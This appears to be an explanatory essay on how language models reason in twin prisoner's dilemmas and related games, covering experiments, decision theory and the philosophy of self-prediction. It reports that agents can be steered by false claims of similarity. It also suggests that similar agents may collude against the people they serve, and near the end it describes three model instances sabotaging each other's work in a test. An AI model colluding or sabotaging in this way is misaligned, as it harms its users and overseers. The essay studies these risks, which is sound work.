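| Qwen 3.5 27B | Reaches 100% between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, increasing slowly |

The range from 60% to 80% fits the two readings of "similar", which have thresholds of 50% and 75%, because the lowest scores the researchers tested above those thresholds were 60% and 80%.

The exact rates are uncertain because there were only ten answers at each score, but the difference between models that always cooperate at 100% and one that never does is too large to be chance. The researchers chose the leading models in their sample partly because they cost about the same to run, and several are smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' models, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

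### The reasons the models gave

Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was an important justification for every model. The models rarely appealed to both players' total payoff, which counts against altruism as the explanation. Superrational arguments became steadily more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers.

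Claude Haiku 4.5 argued both ways at a score of 80%. In one answer, it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, which is correct if an opponent that doesn't match its choice does the opposite. In another, it reasoned that both players would see that defection was dominant and would therefore defect. It also used this second argument at 100%. Finney made the same objection to Hofstadter, that rational players will choose alike but will both defect. This reasoning may explain why Claude's cooperation collapsed at the highest scores, since the more alike the players are, the more certain it seems that the other will also find the dominance argument convincing.

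GPT-5.4 mini relied on the dominance argument even when the score was 100%. At exactly 50%, where cooperating and defecting have equal expected payoffs, Kimi K2.6 cooperated in one answer because mutual cooperation was possible. In the other, it defected because defecting was safer if the score was slightly wrong.

### Where the choices fit the theory

The models' choices shifted with the payoffs roughly as the *b*-similarity equilibrium predicts. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit a cooperator gives the other player from 2 to 5 or 10, the predicted threshold for cooperation fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%. Claude also began cooperating at lower scores but still stopped cooperating near 100%, and GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting.

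More reasoning brought Gemini's choices closer to the theory. At the highest reasoning setting, it defected below 50% and cooperated above 50%. When the researchers gave only each player's ranking of the outcomes, without numbers, the models filled in their own, usually the standard payoffs or a rescaled version.

The fit was worse in other games. In the three-player public goods game, the predicted threshold is also 50%, but only Gemini contributed at high rates, starting at a score of 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models contributed less because the chance that both other players would match them was low, only 25% at a score of 50%. That reasoning would be a mistake, because even one matching contribution is worth something.

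In the Stag Hunt, models treated low similarity scores as a reason not to hunt the stag, even though hunting it together is stable at any level of similarity. Gemma made the same kind of inference in the game of chicken, where it always drove straight at a score of 0%. Two copies of Gemma given this score would crash. Gemma took the score to mean that the other driver would do the opposite and swerve, not that the two drivers' choices were unrelated.

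### Scores that carry no information

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about how the other player will choose. To test whether this affects models' choices, Kundu and colleagues gave them different accounts of where the score came from. The sources included decision problems like Newcomb's, moral dilemmas, expert-level science questions, a personality test and a survey of interests, with questions such as how much one would like to drive a bus. In two control conditions, the score compared coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent.

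The source of the score made little difference, although the prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant it was. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from the random sequences. Only DeepSeek and Gemma usually ignored those scores, and at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. When the prompt named a source, Claude kept cooperating at high scores, so its refusal to do so in the first experiment may have depended on the wording.

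Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt stated that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable. The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation. When it described how *different* the agents were, with the percentages reversed, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0% different. Gemma would therefore defect against an agent described as 20% different, even though it would cooperate if the same agent were described as 80% similar.

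These results are strong evidence that the models are not simply good evidential reasoners. They can calculate what follows from a given correlation, but several of them don't check whether the correlation exists. A person or program could exploit them by claiming a high score and then defecting.

### Models that rate their own similarity

Kundu and colleagues also had five models produce the scores. The models answered questions from four of the sources, 150 from each. The researchers first measured how often two models gave the same answer. They then showed each model another's answers and explanations and asked it to rate how similar the two models were. They didn't show the judging model its own answers for comparison, or tell it that it would later receive its rating as a score in a prisoner's dilemma.

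Nearly all the scores, from either method, were between 62% and 99%. The exception was the measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where models often gave different answers but still rated themselves as very similar to one another. The ratings depended more on the judge than on the model being judged, and they fell when the judge saw the answers without the explanations. Models that give similar explanations can reach different conclusions, and the judges seem to have given too much weight to the explanations.

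The models then played the prisoner's dilemma with these scores. With the standard payoffs, the average payoff is 1 plus the rate of cooperation.

| Source of the score | Average payoff, measured agreement | Average payoff, models' own ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

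On Humanity's Last Exam, replacing measured agreement with the models' own ratings raised cooperation from about 2% to 62%. The ratings were inflated, so this increase is not necessarily an improvement. However, agreement on science questions is also a weak standard.

The highest average in any condition was 1.80, for ratings based only on explanations of answers to the personality test. One of the five models was GPT-5.4 mini, which had defected at every score in the earlier experiment. If it again defected every time, the other four must have cooperated in every game to produce that average, and they got nothing from their games against GPT-5.4 mini.

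### The name of the opponent

The similarity scores describe how alike two agents reason but don't identify the opponent. A model that learns it is facing itself might cooperate out of something like loyalty, rather than because its opponent reasons similarly. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) separated these two possibilities in a study of seven leading models and over 200,000 decisions. According to Kundu and colleagues, the models learned whether the other player would reach the same conclusion as they did.

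The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Their apparent loyalty to copies was therefore an effect of the expected correlation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking this correlation into account, and the result is the clearest evidence that models respond to the right feature of the situation. But the models differed widely in other respects, and some responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

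A name by itself is weaker evidence of correlation, and its effects are less predictable. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B in a 20-round public goods game for two players. Each player received 10 points per round and could contribute any number of them. Each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. The second claim was false, since GPT-4o played Claude, and Llama played Qwen.

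When both players had instructions to prioritize collective welfare, the models contributed between 0.4 and 2.8 points *less* per round if they believed they were playing themselves. When both had instructions to maximize their own payoff, they contributed between 2.0 and 3.3 points more. (One sentence in the paper has the second result the other way round, but its table of differences and the rest of its discussion support the increase.)

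The selfish players behaved as EDT would suggest. For each point a player contributes, they lose 0.2 points and the other player gains 0.8, so contributing raises their expected score in a single round if the other player has more than a 25% chance of making the same change. But this doesn't explain why the players with collective instructions contributed less.

The effect also depended on the details of the prompt. In a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasoning. The differences for the same two kinds of pair shrank to at most about 0.6 points and went in both directions. Repeating the rules may have distorted the first study's results. Claude's reasoning sometimes called the repeated rules reminders, and in one game it counted seven. The game also lasted 20 rounds, so players could respond to each other's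 earlier contributions, which makes it hard to isolate what they inferred from the name.

### Inferring similarity from past behavior

Kundu and colleagues gave the models only a number about the opponent. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) let agents work out how similar they were to each other. They report that agents built on foundation models (large pretrained models, such as language models) consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas if they plan optimally. Standard game theory predicts that such agents will defect.

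These agents were in a different position from CoopEval's models, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. CoopEval's models made a single choice with no sign that the other player resembled them, while Meulemans and colleagues' agents had a record of past behavior and used predictions of their own actions in planning. The researchers explain the result with the idea behind their embedded equilibrium, that an agent treats its own choice as evidence about a partner that has behaved similarly.

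According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents received either a record of their complete history with each other or a record of parallel games in which both had played the same computer-controlled characters. Cooperation between agents given the second kind of record is better evidence for the theory. Agents with a shared history may cooperate because they reward and punish each other, as Weis and colleagues' small networks learned to do. Agents that have only played the same third parties haven't had a chance to do that, so they can only use the record to learn how the other behaves.

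Cooperation after "optimal planning" doesn't show that a language model would cooperate if a user described the game to it. An agent that predicts the result of each possible action and picks the best one already follows a procedure similar to EDT. A model that answers in text has to choose between decision theories. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, reasoned like a CDT agent even when told that the other player was 100% similar.

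### Capability and sympathy for EDT

Researchers can also ask models directly which decision theory they favor. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) wrote *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* for this purpose. The research organization Epoch AI describes the current version, DTBench, as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. The 407 capability questions have correct answers and ask, for example, what evidential decision theory recommends in a given case. Random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 questions test attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answers.

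Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the capability questions tended to give answers closer to EDT on the attitude questions. Anthropic found the same correlation in its evaluations for the 2026 system card of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote.

One possible explanation is that all models lean toward EDT and the more capable ones are just better at working out what it recommends. To test this, Oesterheld and colleagues controlled for whether a model understood what each theory recommended in a particular scenario. The model's general capability still helped to predict its attitude.

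That doesn't make EDT correct. More capable models are usually also newer, and they differ in their training data and training methods. Many texts about these puzzles are by people who favor taking one box, so a model that learned from more of those texts could give more such answers without better reasoning.

The benchmark is also an imperfect measure of attitudes. Cooper, one of its authors, examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen were "confounded", meaning that a model could have another reason for its answer. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus answered "no" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT could easily agree.

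Cooper judged that EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of the other 17 questions, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of Opus's departures from EDT. Because the two theories rarely disagree on the benchmark, a high "EDT" score mostly shows that a model rejects CDT. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 answers when asked openly which decision theory was correct. The note's main experiment concerns a different model.

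A model that chooses functional decision theory (FDT) when answering a question may not always cooperate in a game. Copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, fell well short of full cooperation in Sinishaw and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas.

### Training can reverse the preference

The main experiment in the research note on Kimi shows how easily training can change these attitudes. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behavior more likely. Each training problem was a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model with the same prompt, often told as a story. In one story, two stallholders must each decide whether to hold or cut their prices.

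For each problem, the model produced 16 answers. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers are "cooperate" and 8 are "defect". With the standard payoffs, each "cooperate" answer is scored against 7 other "cooperate" answers and 8 "defect" answers, and averages 14/15, or about 0.93. Each "defect" answer is scored against 8 "cooperate" answers and 7 other "defect" answers, and averages 31/15, or about 2.07. Training therefore favors defection, although the model would do better if all 16 answers were "cooperate". Independently randomizing copies learn to defect through trial and error in the same way.

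The training also changed Kimi's answers to questions outside the games. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and only 2 moved the other way. Kimi never agreed before training that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, but it agreed in 18 of 20 answers afterwards.

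The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they consider it very unlikely that companies train models on problems so close to the twin dilemma. They think more ordinary training with several agents could push models in the same direction, though perhaps much more weakly. The experiment shows that a model's view of decision theory can be a by-product of how its developers scored its answers.

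### Reasoning or repeating

Language models have been trained on Hofstadter, Lewis and many online discussions of these problems, so a model that gives a superrational argument may be repeating one. The best evidence that some models do more than repeat arguments is that their choices change with the payoffs. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma lowered their thresholds for cooperating when the benefit of cooperation rose from 2 to 5, and the thresholds they calculated in writing were correct. Having learned only that "copies should cooperate" would not explain this change. Za and colleagues' finding that models cooperated just as much with a correlated stranger as with a copy is further evidence, because most familiar versions of the argument are about copies.

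On the other hand, a model that understood why similarity matters shouldn't cooperate just because two random sequences of coin tosses agree. Its choice also shouldn't depend on whether a prompt describes two agents as 80% similar or 20% different. In these cases, the word "similar" itself seems to trigger the argument for cooperating. Most plausibly, these models have learned a method from texts and can apply it to new numbers, but often apply it where its assumptions don't hold. People who help a stranger who shares their birthday may be making a related mistake.

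The models' written reasoning can't settle the matter, because it may not reflect what produced the answer, and Long and Teplica mention research that found such explanations unreliable. But it can still be informative. Before training, in the problem about the stallholders, Kimi first concluded that slashing prices was dominant, then mentioned Newcomb's problem and Hofstadter, and reversed its conclusion several times. One reason it gave for holding prices was that many similar puzzles for language models "are designed to elicit this cooperation". A model that chooses the answer a puzzle seems designed to elicit might choose differently when negotiating for a customer.

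A better test would be to repeat Shafir and Tversky's experiment with a model and tell it what its copy has already chosen. A model that cooperates because its choice is evidence about the copy's choice should then defect, while one that has learned to be nice to copies should still cooperate.

Rewording a question can also help show what an answer depends on. After its training, Kimi nearly always agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, where many users favor cooperating, recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, the trained model answered "no" all 20 times. In its reasoning, it returned to the view that cooperation is rational.

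## Individual autonomy among agents that mirror each other

An agent that cooperates because its copy will do the same is making a choice while treating that choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Some philosophers deny that this is possible. Even if it is, the agent may be acting for a group rather than pursuing its own aims, and anyone who controls its evidence about other agents may also control what it does.

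### Predicting one's own choice

In 1977, long before publishing on dependency equilibria, Spohn argued that people assign no probabilities to the acts they are choosing between. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends the same thesis. The thesis excludes only predictions of a choice one is currently making, so people can still predict other people's choices and their own future ones.

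Spohn's simplest argument is that predictions of one's own choice have no use, because a person chooses the act they like best however likely they thought they were to choose it. Levi argues from betting. If an agent that prefers cooperating to defecting is offered a ticket that pays 1 if it cooperates, it can make the ticket pay, so it should be willing to buy it at any price up to 1. If that price measures its probability of cooperating, the agent is already certain that it will cooperate. Levi holds that an act one is certain not to perform is no longer an option, so the agent has only one option left and nothing to decide. He considers such probabilities useless to someone who is deliberating, but not incoherent.

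Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that bets are a poor measure of belief when betting changes the outcome. Hájek is confident of falling asleep on any given night, but would still be awake at 5 a.m. if a million dollars depended on it. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, had already concluded that probabilities and betting rates are less tightly connected than they seem. Hájek adds that an agent can be certain of choosing rationally without yet knowing which option is rational. Two copies may likewise be sure that they will reach the same answer without yet knowing what it will be.

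The thesis also rules out more predictions than its defenders might like. If I believe that my twin will choose as I do, any probability I give to the twin's choice is also a probability for mine, so I would have to stop predicting the twin as well. If I know a great deal about two agents and know that I am one of them, but not which, I would have to stop predicting both. An agent that can't tell whether it is the original or a simulation is in much the same position.

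### What evidential reasoning needs

The thesis threatens EDT because EDT's formula uses P(*S* | *A*), the probability of a state given an act. This is usually defined as P(*S* and *A*) divided by P(*A*), and an agent with no probability for *A* can't do the division.

Levi thinks that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem for this reason. He reads the story as giving the probability of each choice given the prediction, but EDT requires the probability of each prediction given the choice. To calculate the second from the first, the agent must assign a probability to each prediction, which also fixes the probability of each of its own choices.

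This can change what an agent should do. Suppose it knows that it cooperates 95% of the time when a certain near-copy cooperates, and 5% of the time when the near-copy defects. Let *q* be the probability that the near-copy cooperates. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the near-copy cooperates given that the agent does is

0.95*q* / (0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)),

and the bottom line of this fraction is the agent's probability of cooperating. If *q* is ½, the near-copy cooperates with probability 0.95 if the agent cooperates and 0.05 if it defects, so an EDT agent cooperates. If *q* is 1%, the two probabilities are about 0.16 and 0.0005. The gap is well below ½, so the agent defects, although the two players are as closely linked as before. With the standard payoffs, it cooperates only if *q* is between about 5% and 95%.

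An exact copy is a much easier case. If the two always match, the copy is certain to cooperate given that the agent cooperates (for any *q* above 0) and to defect given that the agent defects (for any *q* below 1). The agent only needs to know that if it cooperates, its copy will too. It can know this without predicting its own choice, because the two run the same program.

Levi accepts theories that evaluate acts by the probabilities of their consequences given each act, so long as they don't assign probabilities to the acts. Hájek also prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios of unconditional probabilities. So even if Levi is right about self-prediction, an agent can treat its choice as evidence of another agent's choice when it directly knows how the two are linked. The agent has a problem when it must infer the link from a track record, as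 it usually must with a near-copy.

Levi holds that agents can't assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating, and he accepts that this counts against both Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory (CDT). CDT's formula uses the probability that the other player cooperates. If the agent expects both players to act alike, this is also the probability that it will cooperate itself. The probability doesn't affect what CDT recommends in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does in chicken.

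### Deciding in place of predicting

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, thinks that a deliberating agent needs beliefs about what it will do. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes his model. The agent grows more confident that it will decide to cooperate as cooperating comes to look better, and it has made its decision once it is certain. These beliefs are self-fulfilling, so forming one provides evidence for it, and the agent may therefore set aside any earlier evidence about its likely choice. But it may not use the belief as a reason for making that choice. Joyce agrees with his opponents that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy.

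Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between its acts and the state of the world, so Newcomb's problem is a real decision and a counterexample to EDT. Like the tickle defence, this argument is plausible when the correlation comes from habits or upbringing, but less so with an exact copy, because any evidence the agent creates about its own act by deciding is equally evidence about the copy's act.

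Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words, since Levi would use "intentions" for what Joyce calls self-fulfilling beliefs. Their *Heart of DARCness* (2019) defends a narrow version of the thesis. In their example, a landlady asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While he is making up his mind, he can answer the second question only by answering the first. His phone might predict the order from his past breakfasts, but the phone's forecast would not be his decision. Vavova's *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) likewise argues that Hájek refutes some bad arguments for the thesis but overlooks its most plausible version.

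The narrow version doesn't interfere with cooperation between copies. An agent can ask "what will my copy do if I cooperate?" without consulting evidence about whether it will itself cooperate, so it can leave that question open until it decides.

### A copy that notices a difference

Suppose two agents begin as exact copies, and one notices that its log of past tasks has an entry the other's lacks. It reasons that they are no longer exact copies, so their choices are no longer linked and it can defect for a payoff of 3.

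But the other agent shares the procedure that led to this conclusion. If it also noticed the difference between the logs, it has found the same excuse, so both defect and get 1.

Let *n* be the probability, once the agent has noticed, that the other has noticed as well and will respond in the same way. If the other hasn't noticed, it cooperates as before. An agent that takes the difference as a reason to defect expects

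*n* × 1 + (1 − *n*) × 3 = 3 − 2*n*.

An agent that ignores the difference and cooperates expects a payoff of 2, because the other agent cooperates whether or not it has noticed the difference. Defecting is better only if *n* is below ½. So *n* determines the better choice in the same way as the similarity value *b*, with the same threshold.

Thinking harder doesn't make an agent's decision independent of the other's. It can reason about what the other agent thinks it has noticed, but the other can do the same, and they may share each extra step. A difference between the agents matters if it changes what they decide, which can't be judged from the size of the difference. Different serial numbers don't matter unless the decision procedure uses them, while a small change in training might turn one of the agents into a follower of causal decision theory (CDT).

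Differences that only one agent can see are harder to dismiss. Suppose each agent has an independent 10% chance of noticing some oddity about itself. Then *n* is 10%, and an agent that notices an oddity expects 2.8 from defecting, so EDT recommends defection. If both agents follow this recommendation, each cooperates 90% of the time and expects only 1.9 before it knows whether it will notice anything. Both would do better by committing in advance to ignore such oddities. An agent that evaluates whole policies, as Demski recommends, would ignore them even without a commitment.

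### I, we and everyone

Hofstadter's superrational player wants the highest payoff for itself and cooperates because the others will choose as it does. Players also cooperate under two other theories, but they ask a different question when deciding.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed the theory of *team reasoning*, in which each player asks "what should we do?", finds the combination of actions that best serves the group's aim, and then does its part. People reason this way when they identify with a group, whether or not its members think alike.

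In the economist John Roemer's *Kantian optimization*, each player still judges by its own payoff, but chooses the action it would want everyone to take. If the players' positions differ, then under Roemer's best-known rule, they are in equilibrium when none of them would want everyone to raise or lower their contributions by the same percentage. Kundu and colleagues group Roemer's idea with Hofstadter's and with EDT, and all three give the same answer for exact copies in a symmetric game. But a Kantian optimizer doesn't have to believe that its choice is evidence of anyone else's.

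With the standard payoffs, all three kinds of player cooperate. The superrational player and the Kantian both compare a payoff of 2 for universal cooperation with 1 for universal defection. If the team's aim is the largest total, the team reasoner compares a total of 4 for mutual cooperation with 3 if one player defects and 2 if both do.

Superrationality and team reasoning can recommend different choices even here if the other player is unreliable. Suppose the other player has a 30% chance of reasoning as the agent does and a 70% chance of always defecting. A superrational player expects 0.6 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects. A team reasoner who counts the defector's payoff as part of the total still cooperates, because cooperating costs it 1 and gives the other player 2. Roemer's theory doesn't directly apply, because it is about people who trust each other to optimize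 in the same way.

All three also differ in a game with unequal stakes, in which Cora and Dev contribute to a shared project. Each unit that either player contributes adds 1 to Cora's payoff and 4 to Dev's, and contributing *x* units subtracts *x*²/2 from the contributor's payoff.

| How they reason | Cora contributes | Dev contributes | Cora's payoff | Dev's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
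| Each alone (Nash equilibrium) | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 12 |
| As a team, for the largest total | 5 | 5 | −2.5 | 27.5 |
| As Kantian optimizers | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 18 |

The table has no row for superrationality because Hofstadter's argument doesn't determine how much to contribute. Even if Cora and Dev had to contribute the same amount, Cora would choose 2 units each and Dev would choose 8.

Team reasoning produces the largest total, 25, but leaves Cora with less than zero, when she could have had 4.5 by acting alone. A team could adopt a different aim, such as the best plan that benefits every member, and the theory doesn't specify which aim to choose. In the Kantian result, neither player could do better without the other doing worse. But Dev gets all of the improvement over acting alone, so Cora has no selfish reason to prefer that result.

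### Is the choice still one's own?

Fourny, who rejects the assumption that opponents' choices stay fixed, distinguishes two meanings of free choice. In the stronger sense, which standard game theory assumes, a choice is free if it is independent of everyone else's. In the weaker sense, a choice is free if the agent could have acted otherwise. An agent facing its copy can be free only in the weaker sense.

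A player who treats the other's choice as fixed picks a row of the payoff table and leaves the column to the other player. An agent that chooses for both copies has only two outcomes to pick from, but its choice settles which of them occurs. It can't get the 3 that goes to a lone defector, but that was never possible against an exact copy with the same input, so the agent gives up nothing it had. In this sense, choosing for all copies expands individual choice. A defender of causal decision theory will say that the agent has gained an accurate forecast but no extra control.

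Neither copy has to wait for the other or obey it, and each can say with equal right that its choice settles both. The copies also don't have to be predictable. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the idea that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about it and even if its decisions involve no chance. Two copies could still match under those conditions, because each reaches its answer by deliberating, not by forecasting the other.

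An agent does have something to lose if it treats its own choice and a near-copy's as one, because the two can choose differently. It should give the link between their choices only as much weight as its evidence supports.

Team reasoning requires more of a player than either of the other theories, because the player must also replace its own aims with the group's. Cora could reason exactly as Dev does and still want her 4.5. If she contributes 5 units for the team, she is no longer choosing by her own aims. She may do so gladly, as people often do, but her similarity to Dev alone gives her no reason to.

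### Steering an agent through its evidence

Fourny observes that people who believe everyone can anticipate their actions are less likely to betray others, whether or not the belief is true. Anyone who can create this belief can therefore change how a person acts without offering or threatening anything.

Agents that act on similarity are open to the same influence, because they can't gather all the evidence themselves. An agent may know its own reasoning directly, but it depends on code, records or someone's report to learn how the other agent reasons. A defector can exploit this by posing as a copy, and it doesn't have to back up the lie later, as it would a threat. If the lie works, the defector gets 3 instead of 1, so a false certificate of similarity is worth up to 2 to it.

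A sensible agent discounts evidence of similarity to allow for the chance that it is false. Suppose the similarity value on a certificate is 80%. The agent thinks that the certificate is genuine with probability *h*, and that anyone with a forged one always defects. The effective similarity value is then 0.8*h*, which is above ½ only if *h* is above 62.5%. The language models that cooperated because of matching random sequences made no such discount.

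Someone can also make two copies defect by convincing them that they have nothing in common, and each copy then loses 1. A customer or regulator might want to do this to two sellers' agents that would otherwise keep prices high.

A manipulator doesn't have to lie about similarity. In the example of the near-copy that matches the agent 95% of the time, an EDT agent defects once it is sure enough that the near-copy will defect. Showing the agent selected cases in which players like it defected would be enough to convince it. Joyce's advice to set aside evidence about one's own likely choice offers some protection, but the same cases are also evidence about the near-copy, which the agent can't reasonably ignore.

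Exact copies are harder to mislead in this way, because statistics about past choices cannot weaken the link between their decisions. To separate them, someone has to make them doubt that they are copies or give them different inputs.

### Failing together

The similarity that helps agents cooperate also leads them to make the same mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they are exact copies reading the same text, all five miss it 10% of the time. Even if shared habits determine the result in only half of cases, all five miss it about 5% of the time. Kundu and colleagues cite research that found similar errors, and similar weaknesses to attack, in models from different laboratories, so using models from several companies may help less than hoped. Agents that recognize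 each other as alike may also cooperate at the expense of the people they serve.

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether agents find more security flaws in software by cooperating, and gave each of 45 agents its own virtual machine. Such a group has an advantage over one agent only if its members don't all look in the same places. The forum post *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, which discusses tests of groups of agents, lists excessive similarity as a problem because the agents generally took the same actions in the same situations.

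Agents can also make the same mistake about each other. In another of Anthropic's tests, three instances of one model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Their instructions conflicted, so they were not exact copies and had a real dispute. But each instance could have guessed from its own case that the others were only following instructions.
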